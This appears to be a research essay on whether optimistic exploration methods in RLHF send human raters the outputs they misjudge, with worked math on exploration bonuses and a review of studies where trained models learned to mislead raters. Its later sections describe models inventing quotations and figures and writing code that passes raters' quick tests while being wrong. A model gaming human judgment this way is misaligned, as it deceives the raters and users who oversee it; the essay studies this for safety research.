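# Whether optimistic exploration directs human labeling toward outputs humans misjudge

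## How does preference training choose which outputs people label?

In preference training, people compare a language model's outputs, and the model is then trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Most of the literature calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers, and it needs relatively little data. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that tens of thousands of human ratings can greatly improve a model's behavior. Ratings still take time and money, so it matters which outputs people see.

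Optimistic exploration is one proposal for choosing which outputs people label. It selects outputs whose reward could still turn out to be high, given the labels so far. These outputs may also be the persuasive, long or hard-to-check ones that people judge least accurately. If so, exploration would collect mistaken labels and train on them, even though it is meant to correct mistakes.

### The training loop

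Training starts from a reference model, the language model before any preference training. In each round, the current language model writes two outputs for the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. A separate reward model learns from all the comparisons collected so far to predict how highly a rater would score an output. The language model then trains to produce outputs with high predicted scores, and the updated model writes the outputs for the next round. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes this loop, with people supplying the labels.

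The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If A's score is one point higher, its chance is 73 percent, and if it is three points higher, its chance is 95 percent. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

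If the language model trained on the learned reward alone, it could wander into outputs unlike anything a rater has scored. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average learned reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the KL weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The best model under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward. Suppose one output scores half a point more than another. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by 2.7. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 22,000, so the learned reward almost completely outweighs the reference probabilities.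 The arguments for exploration mostly concern small β.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) computes rewards from the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model. An output's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model. Training adjusts the language model so that these implied rewards fit the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula.

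Raters in this loop see whatever the current model happens to write, and nothing selects outputs for how informative their labels would be. This is passive exploration, which Dwaracherla and colleagues describe as typical of systems at the time. Offline training is even more passive, since it uses a fixed set of comparisons and collects no more.

A developer can choose outputs for labeling more deliberately by selecting among those the language model has written or by changing which outputs it tends to write. Dwaracherla and colleagues had a language model write 100 candidate outputs for each prompt and used an algorithm to pick which two to label. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds an exploration bonus to the training objective. This term favors uncertain or rarely sampled outputs, so the language model produces more of them.

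### What a label can get wrong

Every output has a true quality, which is how good it is, a rater judgment, which is how good a rater thinks it is, and a learned reward, which is how good the reward model predicts the rater will think it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction under other names in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and their programming experiment illustrates how the three can differ.

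A program in that experiment counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for its problem, an average of about 34 tests. The raters, college students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program. In a pilot study, they typically wrote two or three simple tests and judged the program by the results. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they used a substitute that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49). The raters' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63.

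Preference training can fail in two ways. The reward model can mispredict raters, giving a high score to an output that a person would reject. Raters can also be wrong themselves, approving a bad output, and the reward model then predicts that approval correctly. Reward hacking, which means gaining learned reward or rater approval without gaining true quality, can exploit either failure. Showing the output to a rater fixes the first failure but probably not the second, because another rater is likely to mislabel the output too.

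People use "uncertainty" to mean several things. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more labels reduce it. Dwaracherla and colleagues estimate it by training ten small reward networks on the same labels from different starting points. Where the networks disagree, there are not yet enough labels to determine which output people prefer. Label noise is random rater error, such as a lapse of attention. Repeated labels average it out as long as most of them are right.

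Rater bias is a systematic error, so collecting more labels does not correct it. Suppose 60 percent of raters would choose the worse of two answers because it is longer. As the number of labels on that pair grows from ten to ten thousand, the reward model's epistemic uncertainty almost disappears, but it still learns to give the worse answer the higher score. Low epistemic uncertainty in a reward model is therefore not evidence that its raters are reliable.

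The way exploration experiments generate labels can hide the difference between disagreement among raters and a mistake they share. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simulated rater, a large reward model fitted to human comparisons, which drew each choice at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. When shown the same pair twice, it gave the same label only about 62 percent of the time, roughly the rate expected if raters split three to one. They attributed most of this inconsistency to differences between raters. The experiment therefore treats disagreement as a random draw, and because the simulator's own scores also grade the results, a shared preference can never count as a mistake.

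### The case for optimism

Xie and colleagues give an argument for optimism that has long been standard in reinforcement learning theory. When the reward model has few labels for some kind of output, and a high reward remains possible, training should produce an output of that kind and ask a rater to label it. If the optimistic guess is right, training has found a better output. If it is wrong, the label lowers an inflated estimate and improves the next guess. Another comparison between two familiar outputs would probably have done neither.

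In one example from Dwaracherla and colleagues, a simulated rater preferred the first of two responses to a prompt 57.5 percent of the time. The best method they tried without uncertainty estimates settled permanently on the wrong response. The best method with uncertainty estimates also favored the wrong response at times, but its estimates still left some chance that the other was better, and after 40,000 labels it ranked the two correctly. Across prompts, this second method needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000.

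Passive exploration can have much worse effects than wasting labels. Proposition 2.1 of Xie and colleagues concerns online DPO, which repeats DPO each round on new pairs from the current model. In their example, there are only two possible outputs, a "good" one with a reward of 1 and a "fair" one with a reward of ½. The reference model produces the good output with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is tiny when β is small.

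In almost every round, then, both samples are the fair output. Comparing the fair output with itself fits every candidate model equally well, so training can leave the model unchanged, and the next round repeats this. Xie and colleagues prove that this can continue for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. With a probability of at least about 37 percent, every model produced in those rounds falls at least ⅛ short of the best achievable value of the KL-penalized objective.

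The problem grows rapidly as β falls. The formula covers about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, too few for anyone to notice, but about 260 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

This is a somewhat contrived worst case. The reference model must give the good output a very low probability, and the proof assumes that when several models fit the data equally well, training returns the unhelpful one. The result holds only for β below about 0.087 on this reward scale. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1 when they tested their own exploration method on a language model.

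Later theory has narrowed the case for optimism further. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a method without optimism. Each round, it samples one output from the model currently estimated to be best and one from the reference model. They prove that its regret, the total shortfall against the best possible model, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, the same rate as for optimistic methods.

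This result is compatible with that of Xie and colleagues because the bound includes an extra factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations with β = 1 and six fixed outputs. The method without optimism did almost as well as the optimistic ones, as one would expect from both theories.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, judges the reward model only by whether it ranks the best response first, which is a less demanding standard than judging a fully trained language model. Kang proves that the total loss from wrong top choices then stays finite however long training runs, again without optimism, though the total can be very large. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers and that the best response beats every alternative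 by a fixed margin.

So optimism should help most when β is small and the reference model rarely writes the best output. Raters would also see the least familiar material under these conditions.

All of these proofs assume that the reward that generates raters' choices is also the reward used to judge the outcome. For the concern that raters misjudge outputs, this assumption matters more than any of the constants, because it makes true quality and rater judgment the same quantity by definition. The only failure the proofs can then address is a reward model that mispredicts raters.

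Without the assumption that raters judge correctly, an output chosen by an optimistic method may be neither right nor informative. The method can select a bad output that the rater approves, and training then gets no improvement in true quality and no correction. The label raises the learned reward for similar outputs and reduces the uncertainty that might have led to more labeling. Raters can also reject a good output, but then training only misses an improvement and does not make the model's outputs worse.

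### Is judging easier than producing?

Both Xie and colleagues and Dwaracherla and colleagues hope that preference training can eventually take models beyond what people could write themselves. They argue that people could still rate such outputs correctly because judging is easier than producing. Xie and colleagues point to proofs and programs, which are often much easier to check than to write. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare rating to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to verify. They imagine a model that generates millions or billions of ideas, one of them ingenious, and suggest that enough human feedback could pick it out.

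Checking an output does seem easier than producing it for proofs and tested programs, but optimistic exploration also needs raters to be right more often than not about the particular outputs it selects. Checking an argument can be far easier than writing it and still be too hard for a rater who has three minutes, which is what Wen and colleagues allowed for questions about a passage of some 5,000 tokens. The comparison with NP-complete problems also assumes a checking procedure that never accepts a wrong solution, which someone reading a policy memo or a medical explanation doesn't have.

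Whether exploration can rely on human judgment depends more on whether raters make the same mistakes than on how often they make them. Suppose there are a million ideas, one of them ingenious, and raters wrongly approve only one in a thousand of the others. They would then approve about a thousand bad ideas along with the good one. A second round of rating would remove nearly all of the bad ideas if the errors were random and independent, but further rounds would remove none if the same ideas fooled every rater.

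### Four links in the worry

The claim that optimistic exploration entrenches rater error combines several claims that could each be false. It holds only if all of the following do:

1. **Optimistic methods really do select uncertain outputs.** This is less obvious than the name suggests. Li and colleagues argue that several earlier exploration bonuses push the language model back toward outputs the reference model already favors. Such a bonus would bring little of the promised benefit, and little of the feared harm.
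2. **Raters err more on those outputs, and they err upward.** Unfamiliar outputs might be harder to judge without being easier to overrate. If raters distrust what they cannot follow, exploration will lose good outputs and will not reward bad ones.
3. **The errors persist through training.** A wrong label is one data point among thousands. Later labels on similar outputs may reverse it, provided that the method keeps asking and that other raters do not make the same mistake.
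4. **The result is worse than under passive exploration.** Ordinary training is no safe baseline. Wen and colleagues found that it made wrong answers more convincing to raters with no exploration bonus involved. The fair comparison is between two models trained on the same number of labels from the same raters and then graded on true quality.

Nobody appears to have tested all four together with human raters. The available studies each cover one or two of them, often with a simulated rater whose judgment is correct by construction. Such experiments can be good evidence of which outputs a method selects, but not of whether people would have misjudged those outputs.

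## Which outputs do optimistic methods send to raters?

Methods called optimistic select quite different outputs for labeling. Some choose them using an estimate of how uncertain the learned reward is, while others rely on an exploration bonus and never measure uncertainty.

### Selecting by estimated uncertainty

The textbook form of optimism is the upper confidence bound. It adds k standard deviations to each candidate output's mean predicted reward and selects the output with the highest total. The standard deviation represents epistemic uncertainty, and the developer sets k. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) points out that reliable confidence intervals are extremely hard to construct for neural networks, let alone language models. The usual substitute is disagreement within an ensemble of reward networks.

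Double Thompson sampling, which gave Dwaracherla and colleagues their best results, needs no k. It picks one ensemble member at random and takes the output that member scores highest. It repeats this until it gets a second, different output, or picks one at random after many failed tries. The rater then compares the two. Apart from that random fallback, an output reaches the rater only if some member ranks it first. How often the method selects an output therefore reflects the estimated chance that it is the best.

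Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested infomax, which selects pairs of outputs. Each ensemble member predicts the probability that a rater would prefer one output of a pair to the other. Infomax selects the pair for which these predictions vary most, a rule that does not itself favor good outputs.

A small invented example separates the three rules. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and they score four outputs as follows.

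| Output | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar and good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, unfamiliar, perhaps better | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, poor | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| D, poor | −4 | −1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

Infomax selects C and D because the two members disagree more about that pair than about A and B. One member gives C a 95 percent chance of beating D, and the other gives it 5 percent. For A against B, their predictions are 27 and 73 percent. Thompson sampling selects A and B because each is some member's favorite. An upper confidence bound with k = 1 gives B a total of 2, A a total of 1, and C and D totals of −1, so it also selects A and B. With k = 3, C and D rise to 2 and overtake A. If k is large enough, an optimistic rule mostly selects outputs for their uncertainty.

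The choice of rule matters when the rater makes a mistake. A wrong label on A and B changes which of the two outputs becomes more common after training. A wrong label on C and D reverses the ranking of two outputs that training would avoid anyway, though it can also make the reward model less accurate on other outputs with similar features.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applies the infomax idea while the language model itself keeps learning. For each prompt, the current model writes 16 outputs, drawing each token from the five most likely. For each of the 120 possible pairs, 100 ensemble members predict the choice probability, and the pair whose predictions have the largest variance goes to the rater. The developers call this information-directed exploration. The selection rule has no term for high reward and doesn't use the reward estimate that trains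 the language model.

The method favors high-reward outputs only through its 16 candidates. The current model wrote them all, and earlier training has already moved it toward outputs with high learned reward. The five-token limit also excludes any output that needs an unlikely token at any point. So the method finds the most disputed pair among fairly ordinary outputs rather than searching for unusual ones.

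This ensemble can also capture only some kinds of uncertainty. Each member combines a small network with fixed random weights and a small network that learns from the labels. Training brings the members into agreement where there are many labels, and their random networks still make them differ where there are few. But all members work from the same internal representation of the text, which stays frozen while they learn. If a sound argument and a subtly broken one have nearly the same representation, the members will hardly disagree about the pair. Asghari and colleagues list deeper modeling of uncertainty as future work.

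The selected pair also trains the language model directly. The label updates the reward model, and the next training step moves the language model toward whichever of the two outputs the updated reward model scores higher. An output that a rater has just overrated can therefore become more likely in the same round.

### Replacing the estimate with a bonus

Large ensembles take a lot of computing time, and several groups have looked for ways to be optimistic without them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Self-Exploring Language Models* that many reward models can fit the same labels about equally well. Among these, their method, SELM, favors one that gives its best output a very high score. The language model then trains on that reward and writes the supposedly excellent output for a rater to label.

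The flaw in this plan is that adding 100 points to every score raises the best output's score by 100 and fits the labels just as well. The whole bonus could therefore come from a uniform increase that doesn't change how the reward model ranks outputs. SELM prevents this by subtracting the average reward of the reference model's outputs. Mei and colleagues' method, VPO, prevents it by requiring rewards to average zero over a fixed set of outputs, which they call the calibration distribution.

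SELM's bonus can be worked out in a few lines. Write π(y) for the probability that the current model writes output y, and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. The bonus is

max over π of [average r under π − average r under π_ref − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The best π is again proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). With Z as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

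r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Under π, the average of the log-ratio is exactly the KL divergence, so the average reward minus the penalty comes to β log Z. The average reward under π_ref is β log Z plus β times the average log-ratio over reference outputs. When SELM subtracts one from the other, β log Z cancels and leaves

−β × average over reference outputs of log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The reference model is fixed within a round, so the only way to increase this bonus is to lower log π(y) on outputs drawn from the reference model. The objective also includes the ordinary DPO loss.

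Xie and colleagues derive the same term for their method, XPO, in a different way. For the best possible model, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every output to a given prompt, and that value is the highest achievable score on the KL-penalized objective. Being optimistic means preferring a model that implies a high value. Training can't change an output's true reward, so a model implies a higher value by giving that output a lower probability. XPO's term therefore lowers log π on outputs sampled from the reference model. VPO's bonus lowers log π on outputs from the calibration distribution, so it matches the other two when that distribution is the reference model.

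Two outputs with the same probabilities under both models get the same bonus from this term, even if one has a thousand labels and the other has none. Uncertainty comes in only indirectly, through the DPO loss. Moving away from the labels makes that loss much worse where they are plentiful, and Zhang and colleagues expect the loss to dominate as labels accumulate. The loss does little to offset the bonus where labels are scarce.

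The three methods also differ in the pairs they send to raters. XPO combines an output from the current model with one from the original reference model, so optimism doesn't shape half of the outputs raters see. VPO takes both outputs from the current model. Xie and colleagues report that doing the same in XPO can prevent adequate exploration when β is small.

SELM adds one new output to two that already exist in a dataset, ranks all three, and keeps the best and the worst for training. It discards the new output if it ranks second. At the end of each round, the newly trained model becomes the reference, so in the next round the bonus lowers the probability of what that model writes, whether or not the original model would have written it.

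### What the bonus does to a short list of outputs

None of these papers includes the following calculation, but it follows from their term. Suppose the language model can write only a fixed list of outputs, each with one adjustable score (a logit), and a higher score means a higher probability. A small training step on the SELM and XPO bonus then changes the score of output k in proportion to

π(k) − π_ref(k)

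In an example with three outputs, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and earlier labels have moved the current model's probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The push from the bonus is −0.1 on the most common output, 0 on the middle one and +0.1 on the rarest.

The bonus pushes the model further in whatever direction earlier labels moved it. It raises the rare output here because those labels did, not because the output is rare. If the labels had instead moved the model to 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, the push on the rare output would be −0.05, and the bonus would make it even rarer. If earlier labels favored confident-sounding answers, the bonus will push toward more confident-sounding answers.

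When the current model equals the reference model, the push is exactly zero. Every round of SELM begins this way because the reference has just been reset. An excellent but rare output that no label has affected gets no push.

This is compatible with the guarantee that Xie and colleagues prove for XPO. Their proof assumes that training finds the best of all possible solutions, but real training takes small steps from where it starts. The bonus is lowest at that starting point, where the models are equal, so any departure from it grows. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the objective non-convex, which means that small steps can end at a solution that is not the best.

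Zhang and colleagues derive a matching expression for real language models. The bonus lowers an output's probability with a weight of exp(−implied reward/β), and they conclude that it steers the model toward potentially high rewards. However, the implied reward only measures how far training has already raised an output above its reference probability. The "potentially high" rewards therefore belong to outputs that labels have already made more likely, either directly or because they resemble labeled outputs.

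The short list leaves out several effects. A language model has no separate score for each output, so raising the probability of one answer also raises that of similar answers, including some that no rater has seen. Training also estimates the average over reference outputs from a few samples. If the sample is the common output in the example, the push becomes −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, so the sampled output falls and the others gain in proportion to their current probability. Chance alone can therefore move the model off its balance point. The DPO loss acts at the same time and may outweigh these effects.

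Developers also commonly depart from the formula by computing the bonus only on outputs that lost their comparison, according to Li and colleagues, who do the same. This departure matters more for rater error because the bonus then lowers the probability of only the outputs that raters rejected, from the first step onward. If a rater wrongly rejected a plain, correct answer, the bonus lowers its probability a second time.

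Li and colleagues defend computing the optimism term only on rejected outputs by arguing that these outputs lie in low-probability regions. This seems backward, since the term lowers the probability of the outputs it is computed on. If rejected outputs were already improbable, this would make the model even less likely to produce them.

### Do these bonuses produce optimism?

According to Li and colleagues, a bonus counts as optimistic exactly when it pushes harder on the probability of outputs that have been sampled less often so far. They use the reference model as a stand-in for past sampling, so the derivative of the bonus with respect to π(y) must fall as π_ref(y) rises.

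They then prove that what they call the standard bonus has no effect under a KL penalty. This bonus is the highest achievable value of the KL-penalized objective, with nothing subtracted. That value equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over reference outputs. Substituting the implied reward turns exp(r/β) into π(y)/π_ref(y), and the average of this ratio over reference outputs is the sum of π(y) over all outputs, which is 1. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the bonus is zero for every model, and training produces the same language models as it would without a bonus. This is the problem described earlier, where a constant added to every score offsets the optimism.

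The proof does not cover SELM, XPO or VPO as their developers ran them. SELM subtracts the reference average and VPO calibrates the reward, both to stop the bonus from vanishing. XPO gets its term from a different argument. Li and colleagues say in an appendix that such adaptations are why the earlier methods work in practice, and they count all three as special cases of their General Exploratory Bonus. Their narrower objection to the implemented methods is that the derivations depend on the KL penalty and do not carry over to other ways of keeping the model near the reference.

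With some of those other measures, the unmodified bonus pulls the model back toward outputs the reference model already tends to produce, rather than merely vanishing. Li and colleagues ran the unmodified version as a baseline. Under the KL penalty, its printed scores are identical to those of DPO without a bonus, as the proof implies.

The term in SELM and XPO meets the optimism condition because its derivative with respect to π(y) is proportional to −π_ref(y)/π(y), which falls as π_ref(y) rises. Whether VPO's term meets the condition depends on the calibration distribution. If that distribution is unrelated to the reference model, the derivative does not change with π_ref(y).

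But the condition only compares outputs that have the same probability under the current model. Suppose the current model writes each of two outputs 10 percent of the time, and the reference model wrote one 20 percent of the time and the other 1 percent. An optimistic bonus must favor the one the reference model wrote less often. The condition does not guarantee that rare outputs become more likely when training begins.

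Two bonuses that Li and colleagues propose illustrate this in the short-list setting. When both models give three outputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a bonus that rewards a low average π(y) over reference outputs pushes the most common output's probability down and the other two up. A bonus that rewards a high average 1/π(y) does the opposite. Both bonuses meet the condition. These calculations have the same limits as the earlier one, and they average over all reference outputs, whereas Li and colleagues used rejected outputs in their experiments.

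The trained models' outputs are better evidence. In the last round of training, models trained with each of the three versions of the General Exploratory Bonus produced more outputs with low probability under the reference model than those trained with iterative DPO, which uses the same rounds without a bonus. In a toy problem with 1,000 options, the starting model almost never picked the best one. Training without a bonus settled on an inferior option, while all three versions of the bonus led to the best one.

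On real text, the bonuses changed variety very little. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2 percent for iterative DPO and between 84.2 and 84.5 percent with the bonuses. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 grade coherence from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (nonsense). Under the KL penalty, iterative DPO averaged 1.24, and the three bonuses ranged from 1.08 to 1.32. So the bonuses moved the model toward somewhat less usual text without making it noticeably less coherent. Li and colleagues compared the bonuses only with iterative DPO, so their results do not show whether SELM, XPO or VPO reach rare outputs to the same degree.

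Li and colleagues also fit SE-POPO into their framework, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 in *Avoiding exp(r_max) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-Based Exploration*. The title refers to a weakness in earlier guarantees. Xie and colleagues' bound for XPO contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of possible rewards. When R is 5, this factor is about 22,000. It comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, under which raters almost always choose an output that is far better than the other, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

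SE-POPO bases its optimism on the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1, not on the reward. In Li and colleagues' version, its term averages the sigmoid of the negative implied reward over reference outputs. When the current model is close to the reference, this acts like the SELM term at a quarter of the strength. This effect weakens as the implied reward moves far from zero, so SE-POPO limits how far the bonus can push an output but doesn't change the direction.

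### Uncertain, rare or possibly good

Exploration can target outputs whose reward is uncertain, outputs that are rare under the reference model, or outputs that might be very good. An output can have one of these properties without the others. In the ensemble example, outputs C and D had uncertain rewards but could not have been the best. Rhyming explanations are rare under most reference models, but after raters have rejected a few hundred of them, their reward is known without another label. A common answer to a medical question may still have an uncertain reward if raters have labeled few answers on that subject.

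Infomax and the rule of Asghari and colleagues select for uncertainty. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling select for outputs that could be the best, so uncertainty matters only to the extent that it leaves that possibility open. The optimism condition of Li and colleagues concerns rarity, which they measure by comparing two models, without labels. The SELM and XPO term, at least in the simplified case, amplifies changes that labels have already started.

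This affects how each method could run into rater error. A method that selects for uncertainty will show raters unfamiliar material, both good and bad. One that selects outputs that might be excellent will show them unfamiliar material that resembles earlier winners. If raters chose some of those winners for their polish, the new outputs may resemble them in polish. The bonuses can cause problems even without unfamiliar material, because they can strengthen a preference that raters have already expressed by mistake.

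### Are the selected outputs longer?

Length is the easiest of the suspected features to check. There is reason to expect it to matter, because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make an output about a thousand times less likely, so an output can count as rare merely because it is long. This could partly explain why Li and colleagues found that their bonuses produce outputs with low reference probability, and their diversity and coherence scores do not rule it out.

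Zhang and colleagues report the average length of their models' answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, after each round of training. The lengths below are in characters.

| Starting model | Round | Iterative DPO | SELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 1 | 1,598 | 1,624 | +1.6% |
| Zephyr | 2 | 1,717 | 1,665 | −3.0% |
| Zephyr | 3 | 1,717 | 1,694 | −1.3% |
| Llama-3 | 1 | 1,979 | 1,956 | −1.2% |
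| Llama-3 | 2 | 1,939 | 1,919 | −1.0% |
| Llama-3 | 3 | 1,930 | 1,948 | +0.9% |

SELM's answers are longer in two of the six comparisons and shorter in four, and the gap never exceeds 3 percent. Most of the lengthening happened before any bonus was applied. The Zephyr model's answers averaged 916 characters before preference training and 1,752 after a single round of ordinary DPO, and both the SELM and iterative DPO runs started from the model that round produced.

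These lengths are decent evidence that SELM does not train a more verbose model than iterative DPO does. They are weaker evidence about which outputs were sent for labeling, because they come from finished models' benchmark answers. The outputs SELM generated for ranking during training could have been longer or more varied.

Asghari and colleagues show two pairs that their method would select, both taken before the reward model had seen any labels. One prompt asks whether the sentiment of a passage about drinking water is positive or negative. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The method selected two answers that mean different things, and length played no part.

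The other prompt asks for the main reason, according to an article, for a 1933 order on gold. The least informative pair is two nearly identical sentences of about 30 words each. The outputs in the most informative pair are roughly 115 and 130 words long, and both add explanations to the same basic answer. This is only one example, chosen to illustrate the method. The selection rule rewards disagreement over a pair, not length, but longer outputs have more room to differ, so the rule may well favor them. Longer outputs also give a rater more to check. The longest of the four ends with a claim that is not in the article, that the order aimed to reduce the supply of gold.

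## Which outputs do raters misjudge, and in which direction?

Wen and colleagues made some of the most detailed measurements of rater error by having people judge outputs that language models produced before and after preference training. They describe their work as the first systematic study of models that learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. The training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without optimism, so the results can show that people misjudge a trained model's outputs but not that optimistic exploration causes the errors.

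### Judging outputs before and after training

One task used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with long passages. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. Three to five people reading without a time limit had already settled which option was right. Llama-2-7B, a small language model, chose an option and argued for it. The other task used programming problems from the APPS dataset, for which Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs.

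For the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These raters had the passage and three minutes to decide, though most people would need about fifteen minutes to read it in full. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had already dropped applicants who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model, so these raters were probably more reliable than most paid raters.

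The experiment used three reward signals, two of which were reward models for the questions. One was task-specific and trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments. The other was general and trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers. The third signal was the two-test reward for programs.

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed the raters' verdicts a great deal.

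| Task and reward | Approval of all outputs | Raters' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A verdict counted as approval only if the rater was more than 50 percent confident the output was correct. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance.

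Wen and colleagues do not split the extra errors by direction, but their figures allow an estimate. Every error is either an approved wrong output or a rejected right one. If correctness stayed the same, the rate of approved wrong outputs rose by half the sum of the changes in error rate and approval rate. The rate of rejected right outputs rose by half the difference between those changes, subtracting the approval change from the error change.

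For the task-specific reward model, this gives about 11 more wrong approvals and 5 more wrong rejections per hundred outputs, and for the general one, about 8 more wrong approvals and 1 fewer wrong rejection. Nearly all of the 14 extra errors per hundred programs were wrong approvals. Training mostly increased overrating, though with the task-specific reward model raters also became worse at recognizing right answers.

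The error rate rose for 71, 76 and 90 percent of individual raters in the three settings, so a few gullible raters can't explain the increase. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

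### How wrong outputs won approval

Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence. The original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's looked authoritative. In one case, the trained model made up quotations full of figures on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited those figures as proof that the answer was right. The trained model also quoted real sentences from the passage that did not support its answer. The original model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. The trained model defended one option throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot.

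The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. One passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters who could not follow the code had to rely on tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

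Some of these changes, such as removing contradictions from an argument or stopping a program from crashing on edge cases, would be improvements in any other setting. But raters with little time use visible faults as a sign of deeper ones, and they can't do this once training has removed the visible faults.

### Did the training setup exaggerate the effect?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment and criticize it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They object that the question-answering setup left the model little to learn except how to mislead people, though they don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward this.

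The training code cut each passage to roughly 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward models' input did not include the passage, so they could score whether an argument sounded right but not whether the answer was correct. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models picked the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

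They then gave the full passage to both the language model and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the learned reward rose, whereas it had fallen with the original code.

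Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found milder versions of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the missing information as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long article either. That seems a fair reason to hide the passage from the reward model, but a much weaker reason to cut the language model's input, because a developer would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about.

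The criticism casts little doubt on the human measurements. The raters had the whole passage and still approved 65 to 70 percent of the trained models' wrong answers. It does cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces answers like these. The rerun suggests that a model will learn to answer correctly when it can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it. Persuasion is a bigger danger on prompts where either condition fails.

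### Right answers that raters mark down

Raters also reject some correct outputs. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell.

On the questions, this training had rewarded the right choice regardless of the argument for it. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure, which did not count as approval. Raters of the programs became more confident and better calibrated, perhaps because raters can test a program by running it but have few ways to test an answer given alone.

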